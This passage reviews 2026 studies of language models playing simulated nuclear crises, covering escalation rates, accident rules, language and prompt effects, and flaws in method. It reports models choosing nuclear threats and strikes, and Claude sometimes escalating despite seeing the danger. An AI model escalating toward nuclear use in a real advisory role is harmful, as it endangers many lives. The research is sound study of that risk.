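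The accident rule accounts for two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT had chosen 950 points in one game and 725 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive, and that each model's totals include these accidental escalations. Payne states that GPT's two wars were accidents, but elsewhere cites them as evidence that GPT was willing to choose all-out war.

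Payne's most widely reported figure, that 95% of games included the use of nuclear weapons, also needs careful interpretation. It counts any game with an action at 450 points or above, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are only threats. Claude once chose the threat at 850 because it would keep the conflict "below actual nuclear use". Games also had many choices, about 31 on average, so if each had a 10% chance of reaching 450 points, 96% of games would include at least one such action. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose these actions at most 11% of the time.

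### Why the models escalate

Payne suspects that OpenAI's training explains GPT's restraint. Developers reward models for answers that people consider helpful and harmless, which may have made GPT unlikely to escalate unless it faced certain defeat. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Outsiders can't confirm Payne's explanation without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

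Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate because of their training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats better than the doubts.

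Their main objection is that games between models provide data about models, not people. This is a serious problem for predicting how human leaders would behave, but less so for studying how AI agents behave towards each other. For that purpose, the bigger question is whether the same models would behave similarly in a different game.

### Other simulated crises

Later studies in 2026 used different set-ups from Payne's. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single multiple-choice questions. Across 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of the Claude model Payne tested, never chose to use nuclear weapons.

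These results don't contradict Payne's, because a single question can't produce escalation that builds over many turns. But they suggest that an alarming scenario alone may not explain GPT's behaviour. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT's share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by only 4 percentage points.

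They also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Six games between two models are therefore too few to show reliably how either behaves. Models also chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%).

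The language a model reasons in can also change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If so, a rival that had watched a model play in one language could badly misjudge how it would act in another.

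*Age of LLM* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, in one-on-one matches where neither side could fully see what the other was doing. Of 36 matches under the latest rules, 28 ended in a nuclear victory, four in conquest, three through an ultimatum and one in peace. Nuclear weapons were a recognised way to win the game, so the models' use of them shows that they pursued victory but is not evidence that they would ignore a real danger. Still, newer models were no more willing to make peace when the game rewarded winning.

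In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Michael Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in several strategy exercises. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could get drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, but it agrees with Payne's finding that Claude sometimes recognised a dangerous spiral and escalated anyway. An earlier paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), also found that all five models it tested escalated, though they rarely used nuclear weapons.

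It is still hard to say how much of this behaviour comes from the models and how much from the games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between AI players in a border dispute and argue that nobody yet knows. Open-ended wargames pose a further difficulty, Matlin (2026) points out in *Position*, because a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Payne avoided this with fixed rules, but they favoured the more aggressive side.

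An experiment could separate the two by keeping the models and scenarios the same and changing only the reward for escalation or the deadline. To study capability as well as resolve, the experiment would also have to give each side forces that its rival couldn't see, and let each side prove, exaggerate or hide its forces before the crisis began.
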